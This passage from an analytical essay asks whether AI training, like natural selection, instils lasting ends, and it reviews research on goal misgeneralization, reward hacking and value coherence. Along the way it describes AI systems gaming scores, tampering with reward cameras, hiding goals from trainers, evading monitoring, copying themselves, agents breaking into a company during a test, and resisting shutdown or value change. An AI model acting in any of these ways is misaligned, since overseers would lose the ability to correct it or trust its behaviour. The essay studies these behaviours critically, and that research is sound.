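Powell thinks that image-forming eyes, and minds that use them to guide action, pass this test fairly well because they evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in the relatives of octopuses. He is much more doubtful about human-like culture, which builds on itself over generations and has appeared only once. We can't tell from a single case whether something is extremely unlikely or is likely but slow to happen.

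We should probably expect wants to converge less than eyes do. Light behaves the same way everywhere, so any eye that forms a sharp image has to solve the same optical problem. But animals that want different things may behave alike, as the two foragers did with their fruit, and when they do, selection doesn't favour one want over the other.

### Bees with a conscience

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees do drive the males out of the hive to die when winter approaches, and queens fight rival queens to the death.

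Sharon Street reasons the same way in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, men might feel that they ought to kill children fathered by other men, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street concludes that selection has enormously influenced what we value, which is a problem for anyone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on what we value. If selection shaped our values independently of those truths, our ending up believing them would be a remarkable coincidence. If recognizing those truths helped our ancestors, someone has to explain how. Street thinks it is simpler to explain our values by the fact that people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not they were right to care.

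Neither example shows that the same pressure leads to different ends. Darwin imagines people who kill their brothers because they live like bees, and Street imagines men who kill children because they live like lions. If anything, both examples assume that how a species lives has a strong and fairly predictable effect on what it wants. To show that ends also depend on luck, we would need two species that had lived the same way for a very long time and still wanted different things.

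Our values look less accidental if many species have independently come to love their young, and one could raise this in reply to Street. But it doesn't make those values more likely to be true. That loving parents have more surviving offspring would explain the love equally well in every species, so ten cases don't support moral truth any better than one.

### How broad is a want?

Darwin expected his bees, or any other social animal clever enough, to gain a conscience, or some feeling of right and wrong. He compared this to the sense of beauty, which he believed many animals have, although they admire very different things. So whether two species want the same thing can depend on how broadly we describe what they want.

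Whether separate lineages want the same things depends on how broadly we describe what they want. Animals generally want "what is good for them", so convergence is trivial at that level. At the other extreme, no two animals want the same thing, since even two voles that both want a partner want different ones. Food, safety and offspring lie between these extremes, and they don't recur equally often. Every animal has to get food, and nearly all avoid injury, but many species have no interest in their young. A cod lays millions of eggs and swims away, because looking after them would do it little good.

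A broad description may also describe the selection target instead of what the animals want. A biologist can say that the cat and the hummingbird both want food, meaning whatever gives them energy and materials for their bodies. But a hummingbird eagerly drinks erythritol, which gives it no energy, so it wants something sweet, not food in the biologist's sense. The need for food explains why selection favoured both the hummingbird's taste for sugar and the cat's taste for meat, but neither animal has to want food in general.

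Hunger is a better candidate for a broad end that recurs. A hummingbird that had drunk only erythritol all day would presumably still be hungry and look for something else. Its hunger depends on whether it has enough energy, while its taste determines which drinks it likes. If we knew only that an unfamiliar animal had to find its own food, we could be fairly confident that it got hungry. If we also knew that it lived on nectar, we could guess that it liked sugar. To guess whether it would like diet cola, we would need to know which taste receptor it had inherited.

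## Do the conditions that created evolved ends hold in AI training?

Natural selection gave animals extra ends under particular conditions. Samuelson and Swinkels's forager needed a liking for fruit because she misjudged close cases, and the simulated agents needed a reward for opening boxes because their lives were short. AI training is also a form of optimization pressure, but we need to know whether it resembles those conditions before we guess a system's ends from it, as we can guess an animal's hunger from its need to find food.

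Engineers usually train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word in human writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts billions of connections in the network to make the actual next words more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers or carries out tasks, something scores the results, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Sometimes a program scores the model's code by checking whether it works. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score usually comes from a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer from comparisons they made.

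Heylighen points out that human feedback alone would teach a model facts and grammar far too slowly, because people would have to judge an enormous number of answers. A model therefore gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, before reward has shaped what it does.

| Condition | Natural selection | Training a language model | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process selects for | Surviving descendants | Accurate predictions, then high scores, then sales and use | Less reason to expect a drive to survive, more to expect wants about tasks and approval |
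| What the agent knows when its wants take shape | Almost nothing about what leads to descendants | A great deal about the world, including how people train AI | Less need for extra ends, and more scope to want a high score only as a means |
| What the process can correct | Likings more easily than detailed knowledge | Knowledge in pretraining, mostly tendencies in reinforcement learning | Less need for extra ends, though some of the old imbalance may return |
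| How long a life or task lasts | One lifetime, after which most learning disappears | From one short answer to a long job, with learning carried over to the next | Less need for built-in substitutes for learning |
| How often feedback comes | Offspring are few and arrive late | For almost every word in pretraining, often once per task afterwards | Rare scores tempt engineers to reward means |

### Bred for usefulness

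An animal that stops finding food soon dies, so selection has given animals a drive to stay alive. Heylighen argues that AI systems have no such drive because their survival has never depended on their own efforts. Staff at a data centre keep the electricity on, and if it failed, the model would stop running. People keep the systems that are useful to them, so he expects AI to be submissive, even slavishly eager to please.

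*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) makes a similar case by comparing AI systems to dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, just as wolves do. But breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and for many breeds they have chosen the meek and obedient ones. They have also bred fighting dogs for viciousness, so a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. An army that kept only its deadliest AI systems would be domesticating them in this sense.

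Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to favour selfish systems instead. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own kind at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. He argues that natural selection requires only variation, some resemblance between one version and the next, and versions that spread at different rates, and that AI development meets all three conditions because companies copy and modify whatever succeeds.

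Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy the rival. Companies that carefully check their agents' decisions will also fall behind those that don't. Hendrycks therefore expects people to gradually give up the control that lets them act as breeders.

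Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense, which includes dog breeding, clearly applies to AI. But the selection that reliably produces selfish animals is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which animals reproduce. They add that competition can make products safer. Airlines, for example, compete partly on safety, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of security failures revealed after one of its flights was bombed in 1988.

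The airline example works because passengers hear about crashes, but customers might stay happy with an agent that ignored some of its instructions without their noticing. Hendrycks lists both being useful and only appearing useful among the traits that AI systems might acquire independently, as separate animal lineages acquired eyes. Customers who can't tell the two apart will select for both.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because tests examine only a system's behavior and can easily miss a rare, catastrophic failure. They also think that more useful systems tend to be harder to control. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers that chess programs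 have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is a poor guide to agents that can send emails and spend money.

Selection for usefulness may itself favour some self-maintenance. A company that wants an agent to run a website for a month will prefer one that restarts itself after a crash. It will also prefer one that stops when told to, so this self-maintenance isn't yet a drive to survive no matter what. The comparison with dogs is also limited, because dogs inherited hunger and fear of danger from the wolves that breeders started with. Dog breeding is evidence that people can change an animal's wants, but it doesn't tell us what selection for usefulness alone would produce in a system that didn't inherit such drives.

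To decide between these views, we need cases where the AI systems that serve people best are not the ones that spread most. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a "survival of the most addictive". Suppose a company sells two companion chatbots, and only one of them sometimes advises lonely users to log off and see their friends. Its users may be better off but use it less. If the other chatbot spreads, that is weak evidence for Hendrycks's view. Boudry would say that people had bred it for profit, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

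The evidence for Hendrycks would be stronger if a trait that nobody wanted, such as evading monitoring, became more common from one generation of systems to the next while developers tried to remove it. Boudry similarly says that a truly Darwinian account of AI deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and that the deceptiveness would have to be inherited and help them succeed. The evidence would favour Heylighen and Boudry if developers found such traits and trained against them, and later systems showed less of them even in tests they couldn't detect.

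Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems copying themselves without human supervision could evolve real selfishness. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, though they say evolution hasn't yet produced this behavior. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system is close to evolving by itself.

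Even if self-preserving systems took over the market, they might not value survival for its own sake. Hendrycks explains self-preservation as a means to an agent's other goals, so such an agent, like Omohundro's chess robot, should let itself be replaced by one that would achieve those goals better. Selection would be more likely to make survival an end if agents often failed to see how survival served their other goals.

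### Knowing before wanting

Wolves knew nothing about genes when selection shaped their hunger. A language model, by contrast, already has a great deal of information about causes and effects when reinforcement learning starts. The forager who understood her situation did best without any liking for fruit, and the same reasoning suggests that a model with this information needs fewer extra ends than an animal does.

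For example, suppose training rewards a model for writing programs that work. If the model already understands that checking for empty inputs prevents failures, it can check for that reason. But if it tends to underrate checking in close cases, reinforcement learning will push it to check more often. It might then keep checking even where it knows checking is pointless, like the forager with her liking for fruit. On this account, we should look for extra ends where a model's judgement is systematically poor.

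Natural selection relied on likings partly because it could adjust them more easily than knowledge. Pretraining doesn't have this difficulty with knowledge, since a model can learn about nutrition, for example, from thousands of documents. The training algorithm also has no separate procedures for beliefs and wants. It calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the score, and adjusts all the connections together.

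Some of the imbalance may return in reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the task, so a thousand scores carry at most a thousand bits, about the size of 125 letters of plain text. That is very little information for correcting a model's mistaken beliefs about the world, but it may be enough to strengthen a tendency that pretraining has already produced. Reinforcement learning may therefore sometimes make up for a mistaken belief by changing the model's inclinations, much as selection did for the forager.

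Pretraining may also give a model something like wants. Heylighen says that language models absorb "acquired preferences" from human writing but lack "inherent values", because they have no living body to maintain. But an acquired want can still be an end, like the hockey fan's. To tell whether a model's preference is an end, we would need to know whether it holds across many situations or appears only when a prompt calls for it.

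A model also knows facts about training. A model that wants something unrelated to its task could work out that engineers will change it if it scores badly, and so try to score well. Wolves couldn't do the same, because they don't know about natural selection. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI hiding its selfishness must be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They are right, but an AI that isn't selfish could also have a reason to hide what it wants, even if it wanted only to count sand. Training would then reward its good behaviour without changing its desire to count sand. Training may therefore do less to determine a system's ends when the system knows more about how it is trained.

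### Short tasks and long training

Most of what an animal has learned disappears when it dies, but a network's connections carry over from one task to the next, so in this respect its training resembles one very long life. The agents in the boxes simulation would have needed no reward except food if they had lived long enough in an unchanging world. The resemblance is therefore another reason to expect fewer extra ends from training than from evolution.

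Heylighen notes, however, that engineers freeze a model's connections after training, so it learns nothing lasting from the prompts it receives once released. If a model has come to like something that was useful only in training, ordinary use won't change that. It would be like the agents that kept opening boxes when the boxes were empty.

In an essay published by Human Progress, Boudry recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and only until someone instructs them otherwise. He observes that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. But scoring a model only until the end of a task doesn't guarantee that its wants will end there. Suppose a model practises tidying files in one-hour sessions. It may want the files to be tidy by the end of the hour, or it may want them to be tidy forever. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases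 unless it spent part of the hour preparing for later, which would probably lose it points. Short tasks therefore work against long-term wants only when those wants lower the model's score.

Longer tasks make it harder to know which steps helped. If a model gets a single score after a day of work, thousands of its choices may have contributed. Animals have a similar problem in telling which actions lead to more descendants, and their likings help by giving them feedback on each meal. Engineers can help a program by awarding points for progress, but the program may then pursue the points instead of the task. Marklund and colleagues describe a program that learned to steer a bicycle and earned points for moving closer to its goal. It circled the goal at varying distances and kept collecting points without arriving.

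### Does reward become an end?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that programs trained by reinforcement learning probably won't come to value reward mainly and for its own sake. Many people assume that all such programs want reward, and the bicycle program behaved as if it wanted points. But reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the network, and in many common methods the network never receives it as an input.

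Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The algorithm strengthens whatever happened in the network just before the reward, such as recognizing a can and turning towards the bin. The robot may therefore come to want rubbish in bins, or acquire habits for dealing with cans. If the robot later learns about the button, it can work out that pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons. But Turner sees no reason why the robot would want that, because thoughts about the button have never led to a reward. People can likewise know that heroin feels very good and still not want to take it.

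Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, gave a reason to expect the opposite in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She considered a very capable system that people train by judging its work on many kinds of tasks. The judges sometimes make mistakes, such as preferring a confident report to an accurate one. On those tasks, a system aimed at pleasing the judges scores higher than an honest one. If the judges were wrong about one task in 20, the system aimed at pleasing them would have a small advantage throughout training. Cotra thought that reward itself might become such a system's goal, although the system might also have some other goal.

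Turner and Cotra can agree that if training strengthens the thoughts that led to reward, it will also strengthen thoughts about reward whenever those lead to higher scores. They differ over how often this will happen and whether it will happen before the system has formed other goals. Pretraining makes Cotra's case more plausible than it would be for an animal, because a language model can learn what reward is before it receives any. Turner's case is more plausible if the scores are accurate, because thinking about the score then does little more to raise it than thinking about the task.

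In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a system that is trying to learn what its reward depends on. A box displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the system as its reward. The system can't tell from past experience whether the reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. If this brings more reward, the system will have every reason to continue. The argument assumes a system that plans to get as much reward as possible, though, and Turner doubts that training will produce one.

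Even a system that always thinks about its score may not want it as an end. Like someone who works for good references, it may want high scores only because they keep engineers from changing it or lead them to release it. To test this, we could first convince the system that it can set its own score to the maximum without doing the task. If it wants only to get the task done, it will ignore this option. If it takes the option, we could repeat the test after convincing it that scores no longer affect its training or release. A system that wanted high scores only as a means would then lose interest in them.

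If Cotra is right, optimization pressure would have an unusually strong effect on ends, because systems trained on completely different tasks could all come to want reward. This resembles Hanson's prediction that people will eventually want descendants, since in both cases an agent learns what the process selects for and then wants it directly. If Turner is right, a system trained to sort rubbish and one trained to write software would probably want different things.

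### When people's means get into the score

Even on Turner's view, what engineers reward affects what a system comes to want. If the reward is based on human choices, it may treat people's means as ends. For example, if Alice chose vegetables only for her health, the reward might treat eating vegetables as something she values for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues show that even slight confusion of this kind can ruin the result.

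Take their world with three states again, with a prize worth 100 and a 1 in 100 chance per step of leaving the common state. Marklund and colleagues define a confused score r̂ as a mixture of the reward r and the value V:

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

Here β is the degree of confusion, from 0 for none to 1 for a score that consists entirely of value. Their full definition also allows adding a constant to the score or multiplying it by a positive number, because neither changes which behaviour is best. The table below is calculated from their formulas, with β = 0.03 and values measured relative to the common state.

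| State | Reward | Value | Confused score (β = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Prize | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The intermediate state is unpleasant, but it has almost as much value as the prize because it leads to the prize on the next step. Mixing in 3% of that value raises the intermediate state's score by only about 3 points and hardly changes the prize's score. But an agent then earns 1.9 per step by staying in the intermediate state, compared with about 1.0 for going round to the prize. So an agent that maximizes the confused score will stay there, which is the worst possible result by the true reward. Any confusion above about 2% has this effect.

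The agent gets stuck at such a low level of confusion because it can collect the prize only about once every 102 steps. A point added to the prize is therefore worth less than 0.01 per step, while a point added to the intermediate state is worth a full point per step to an agent that stays there. If the chance of leaving the common state were 1 in 2, a round would take four steps on average, and the confusion would have to exceed about 58% before the agent got stuck. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, will trap the agent if the prize is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

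Real scores could easily contain more than 2% of value. The standard method of learning from comparisons of single steps recovers value (V) instead of reward (r), which is complete confusion (β = 1). Comparing longer stretches of behaviour produces some mixture of the two. But people may not choose exactly as this model assumes, and Marklund and colleagues don't expect real confusion to fit their simple formula.

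Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case in which researchers trained programs to play Atari games using scores learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The trained program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Being on that rung is a good sign that the player will soon reach the key, so it earned points. The program could collect those points indefinitely by staying, while finishing the level would have ended the game.

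Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists often begin by asking such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A score learned from therapists' choices may reward each short success. A cured patient would leave and earn the AI no more points, so the AI might keep asking patients to resist for just a minute and never cure them.

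Marklund and colleagues' last example is an AI that people want to shut down. If the score gives points for steps towards shutdown, the AI could keep taking such steps and never finish. The researchers describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That doesn't seem quite right, because the steps have become the AI's end, and survival is still only a means of collecting more points for them.

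One solution would be to score each action by how much worse it is than the best available one. In the world with three states, the agent would then lose about 2 points for each step it waited in the intermediate state and none for moving on to the prize, so it would have no reason to wait. But in experiments that Marklund and colleagues cite, programs that learned only an approximation of this score did poorly.

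Natural selection has also built means into animals' rewards, usually with better results. In the simulation with boxes, a reward counted as good only if it led agents to eat more. A score learned from human choices is judged instead by how well it predicts what people will choose. It can predict those choices very well and still keep a program on a ladder. Engineers have to notice that the program never gets the key or that the therapist's patients never recover, and this will be much harder when they can't easily tell whether the system has achieved what they wanted.

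## What has been measured in trained AI systems?

A language model's claim that it values honesty for its own sake is weak evidence that it does, since the model learned to write from people who say such things and its developers may have rewarded it for saying them. Its choices are better evidence, but it may choose honesty only as a means to something else.

As with the miser, we would learn more from a choice that persists after its payoff is gone. For example, if a model keeps making backup copies of its work, we could give it a task in which it knows the copies are useless and see whether it still looks for ways to make them. So far, this kind of test has only partly been carried out.

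### Coins, keys and chests

Some of the clearest results come from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs to play CoinRun, where a character gets past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character usually ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so the programs had kept their skills but used them for something other than getting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

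The program might have been aiming for the wall at the end of each level or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built a wall that the character could walk through, and the character walked through it all 114 times it got there. But another part of the program estimates how much reward is coming, and the training algorithm uses those estimates to decide which actions to strengthen. The estimates were highest just before the wall. So the program's actions seemed to be aimed at moving right and its reward estimates at reaching the wall, with neither aimed at the coin.

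The researchers repeated the training from several random starting points and got the same behaviour, so separately trained programs came to share an apparent goal, though not the one their makers intended. The programs shared a design and a training method, which makes them a bit like the hummingbirds and songbirds that altered the same inherited receptor. In another experiment, a program learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Pursuing either the colour or the shape would have earned the same reward in training, so something about the network or the training method must have favoured colour.

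Small changes in training can prevent the mistake. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun program much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to produce a program that could find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept relying on the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to collect coins that had been moved, without any information about its reward in the new levels.

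Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the miser's story. A program earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the program still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay put it at a disadvantage. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was carrying.

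The program appears to have turned a means into an end, but it may still have been pursuing keys only as a means. It had never encountered surplus keys in training and may have been unable to tell that a key was useless.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked one of OpenAI's smaller models to cross a grid to a goal square, and told it what keys and doors do. When there was a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. When there were two equally short paths and the key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. A slight preference for keys would explain this, but so would a suspicion that the key might be useful, as keys in games usually are.

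Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone isn't enough to work out an agent's goals. They also decoded a rough map of where the agent and its goal were from the activity inside the network. If similar methods could show whether the agent expected a door, we could tell whether its behaviour reflected a precaution or a liking.

### Asking models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's preferences are consistent with each other. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked most questions ten times and presented the options in both orders, because a model with no preference often picks "A" (or "B") every time. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them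 and chose later questions where earlier answers had left the ranking unclear.

They then gave each outcome a utility that varies around an average μ with variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability using the bell curve. If x is 1 point better than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better one set of utilities predicts all of a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

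Coherence rose with the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one between Memphis, New York and Chicago, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The models also used their rankings to some extent when they could answer freely. When asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, for example, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

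Some of the rankings were surely not what developers wanted. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, a preference that nobody is likely to have chosen as a training target.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental values. They wrote 20 scenarios in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good result, as hard work makes promotion more likely. Larger models had utilities that better fitted the idea that they valued the starting points for what they led to. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, with hard work making promotion less likely. This is good evidence that the utilities reflect ordinary causes and effects. But it doesn't show that the models would stop favouring hard work if they came to believe it prevented promotion, and promotion may itself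 be only a means.

### Shared values or shared text?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences, and that these preferences were also more alike, even across models from different companies. They call this similarity utility convergence. They suggest it arises because the models learned from much of the same text, which is a simpler explanation than capable minds ending up wanting the same things.

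Galton's problem applies here too, because the models are not independent cases. The open models came from only four families, and models in the same family share much of their text and training. Even models from rival companies were trained on much of the same internet text. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about what a differently trained model would prefer.

Part of the convergence may also come from better measurement. If two models have exactly the same underlying preferences, but half of the variation in each one's measured utilities is noise, those utilities will correlate at only about 0.5. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation will rise to 0.9, although neither model's preferences have changed. Larger models answer more consistently, so we should expect them to look more alike for this reason alone.

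Similar tuning, like similar text, could give models similar preferences. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated assembly of American citizens. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If that little training can change a model's preferences so much, companies that all want a polite and harmless assistant could easily give their models similar preferences. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same tuning to models trained on very different texts, and different tuning to models trained on the same texts.

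A model's utilities can also depend heavily on the role it plays. When the researchers asked a model to answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The utilities a model expresses by default may therefore belong to the assistant character that its developers trained it to play.

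Models from different developers also agree less when someone pressures them to compromise their values. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a test in which researchers steered six models towards compromised answers to questions about conflicting values. Claude Opus refused and offered an alternative that respected the values on 91% of the questions, GPT-5 on 89%, Gemini on 23% and Llama on 12%. Shared preferences in a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to which models will keep to those preferences under pressure.

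Models trained on human text don't necessarily want what people want. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and language models played apprentices in an alchemy game and chose for themselves which of six goals to work on. The models chose differently from the people. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 play the same online game as the people, to check that the difference didn't come only from giving the models a text version.

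### How steady are the preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings that GPT-4o and its smaller version gave changed little when the questions were translated into six other languages, reworded, or hidden among pages of computer code. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) supports part of their account with everyday dilemmas. Models usually made the same choice whether or not the question named the values at stake. Larger models did so more often in the two families where the researchers compared sizes.

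A model's ranking of outcomes can stay the same when the outcomes are reworded and still become inconsistent when they change slightly. If someone prefers a clean river to a new park, they should also prefer an even cleaner river to the park. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into a series of seven, each slightly better than the last. They then had models choose between every outcome in a series and each of 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improved.

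Across 16 versions of recent models, the average pass rate was 59.5%. When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they weren't confused about the ladders. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Without written reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the comparisons, the middle one 54.1%, and the largest 41.3%. All three did better when they reasoned first, but the middle one still had the highest pass rate.

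The test is strict, because a model fails if even one of the six steps goes the wrong way. If each step had an independent chance of about 92% of going the right way, a model would pass only about 60% of the comparisons. The results are therefore compatible with preferences that are mostly in order but unreliable between outcomes the model values almost equally. Mazeika and colleagues compared outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, and a model that ranks such outcomes consistently may still be inconsistent about ones much closer in value.

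Ajayi and colleagues doubt that the failures are just noise, because the models nearly always chose decisively. But the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so even a model with a slight preference would have mostly repeated its answer and looked certain. The failures were also concentrated in certain subjects, which is better evidence against simple noise. Models that reasoned first passed 89% of comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human disagreement about freedom in their training text.

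One of their results fits the idea that models' preferences come largely from shared training text. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through pretraining passed 10.1% of comparisons, and the tuned version passed 79.5%. Some of that gap may come from how the researchers measured preferences. They read the untuned version's preferences from the probabilities it gave to each answer, and such finely graded numbers can fail the test through tiny dips. On a measure that small dips barely affect, the two versions were nearly equal, at 0.964 and 0.957 out of 1. The general order of preferences may already have been there before tuning.

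Effort can reveal preferences that a questionnaire would miss. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to send someone money with a tool that always returned an error. Every model tried harder for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried hardest when they could choose the recipient themselves, and Gemini was still trying in 68% of those runs when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns. This is evidence that the models' preferences affect what they do. It doesn't show why they prefer one recipient to another, since people also work hard for things they want only as a means to something else.

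### One model at sixteen points in its training

Mazeika and colleagues found that models gave moderately positive ratings to outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion. Larger models rated these outcomes no higher than smaller ones did, although we might expect ratings to rise with capability if more capable models understood better how useful power is. With some exceptions, larger models rated coercive power more negatively.

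Reinforcement learning might still teach models to seek power, because it strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate worked examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally got rewards from a program that checked whether its answers to problems in areas such as mathematics or coding were correct.

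The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks, which tempt a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, hack computers or deceive people. In one task, the model organizes a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of this behaviour, and the researchers counted the answers that scored 0.5 or more.

| Point in training | Answers counted, out of 76 | Rate |
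|---|---|---|
| After worked examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After comparisons of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate of the behaviour rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting level. The early rise is doubtful, because most of it came before reinforcement learning began and the rest depends on a difference of six answers at a single step, with lower rates at the steps before and after. The fall is clearer. Between the first copy and the last, the model stopped showing the behaviour on 13 tasks and started showing it on only three. The abstract and the main text give different p-values for this drop, but all are 0.03 or lower. The rate also fell in a larger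 model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested that model only at the beginning and the end.

The scoring is a bigger worry. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same answers as a check and agreed with GPT-4o about 69% of the time on average. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but their figures suggest that Gemini may have counted none of the answers for many of the copies. GPT-4o counted 25.0% of the first copy's answers, and the judges agreed on exactly 75.0%. For the final copy, the figures were 11.8% and 88.2%. The two percentages add up to 100% for at least nine of the 16 copies, as they would if the judges agreed only on the answers GPT-4o didn't count. For the first and final copies, the average gap between the judges' scores was also the same as GPT-4o's average score, as it would be if Gemini gave every answer a zero.

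The simplest explanation is that Gemini scored nearly every answer at or close to zero. In that case, the agreement improved only because GPT-4o counted fewer answers, and Gemini's scores support neither the rise nor the fall. Alparslan and colleagues recommend having people check a sample of the answers, which would help a great deal.

The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so if later copies reasoned for longer, GPT-4o would have seen less of what they planned to do.

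If the fall is real, it may have happened because a reward for correct sums gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. But the test measures what a model writes about an imagined situation, so the final copy may have lost some of these inclinations or may only have become less likely to express them.

Tests in which models use tools to carry out realistic tasks avoid part of this problem. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a set of such tests that vary whether breaking a rule would help with the task, whether anyone is watching, and whether an honest route is open. If a model breaks the rule only when it helps, it probably does so to finish the task. According to the paper, this wouldn't show that models with other final goals would do the same. Motives are harder to judge after a real incident. Still, in August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded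 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

### Why would a model resist a change to its values?

A model might resist having its values changed because it wants to keep them for their own sake or, like Omohundro's chess robot, only because the change would hinder its present goals. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which some of their current preferences had been reversed. Larger models gave lower ratings to big reversals. Either motive could produce this result, and the researchers point out that it doesn't show models actively resisting anything.

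*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) suggests another motive. Researchers took copies of five models and trained each copy to see itself as its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a single running instance, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The training texts contained no preferences, intentions or actions, yet each copy became more likely to reject an operation that would end whatever it took itself to be. The rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for copies that identified with their parameters, 24 for those that identified with preferences and 8 for those that identified with a goal.

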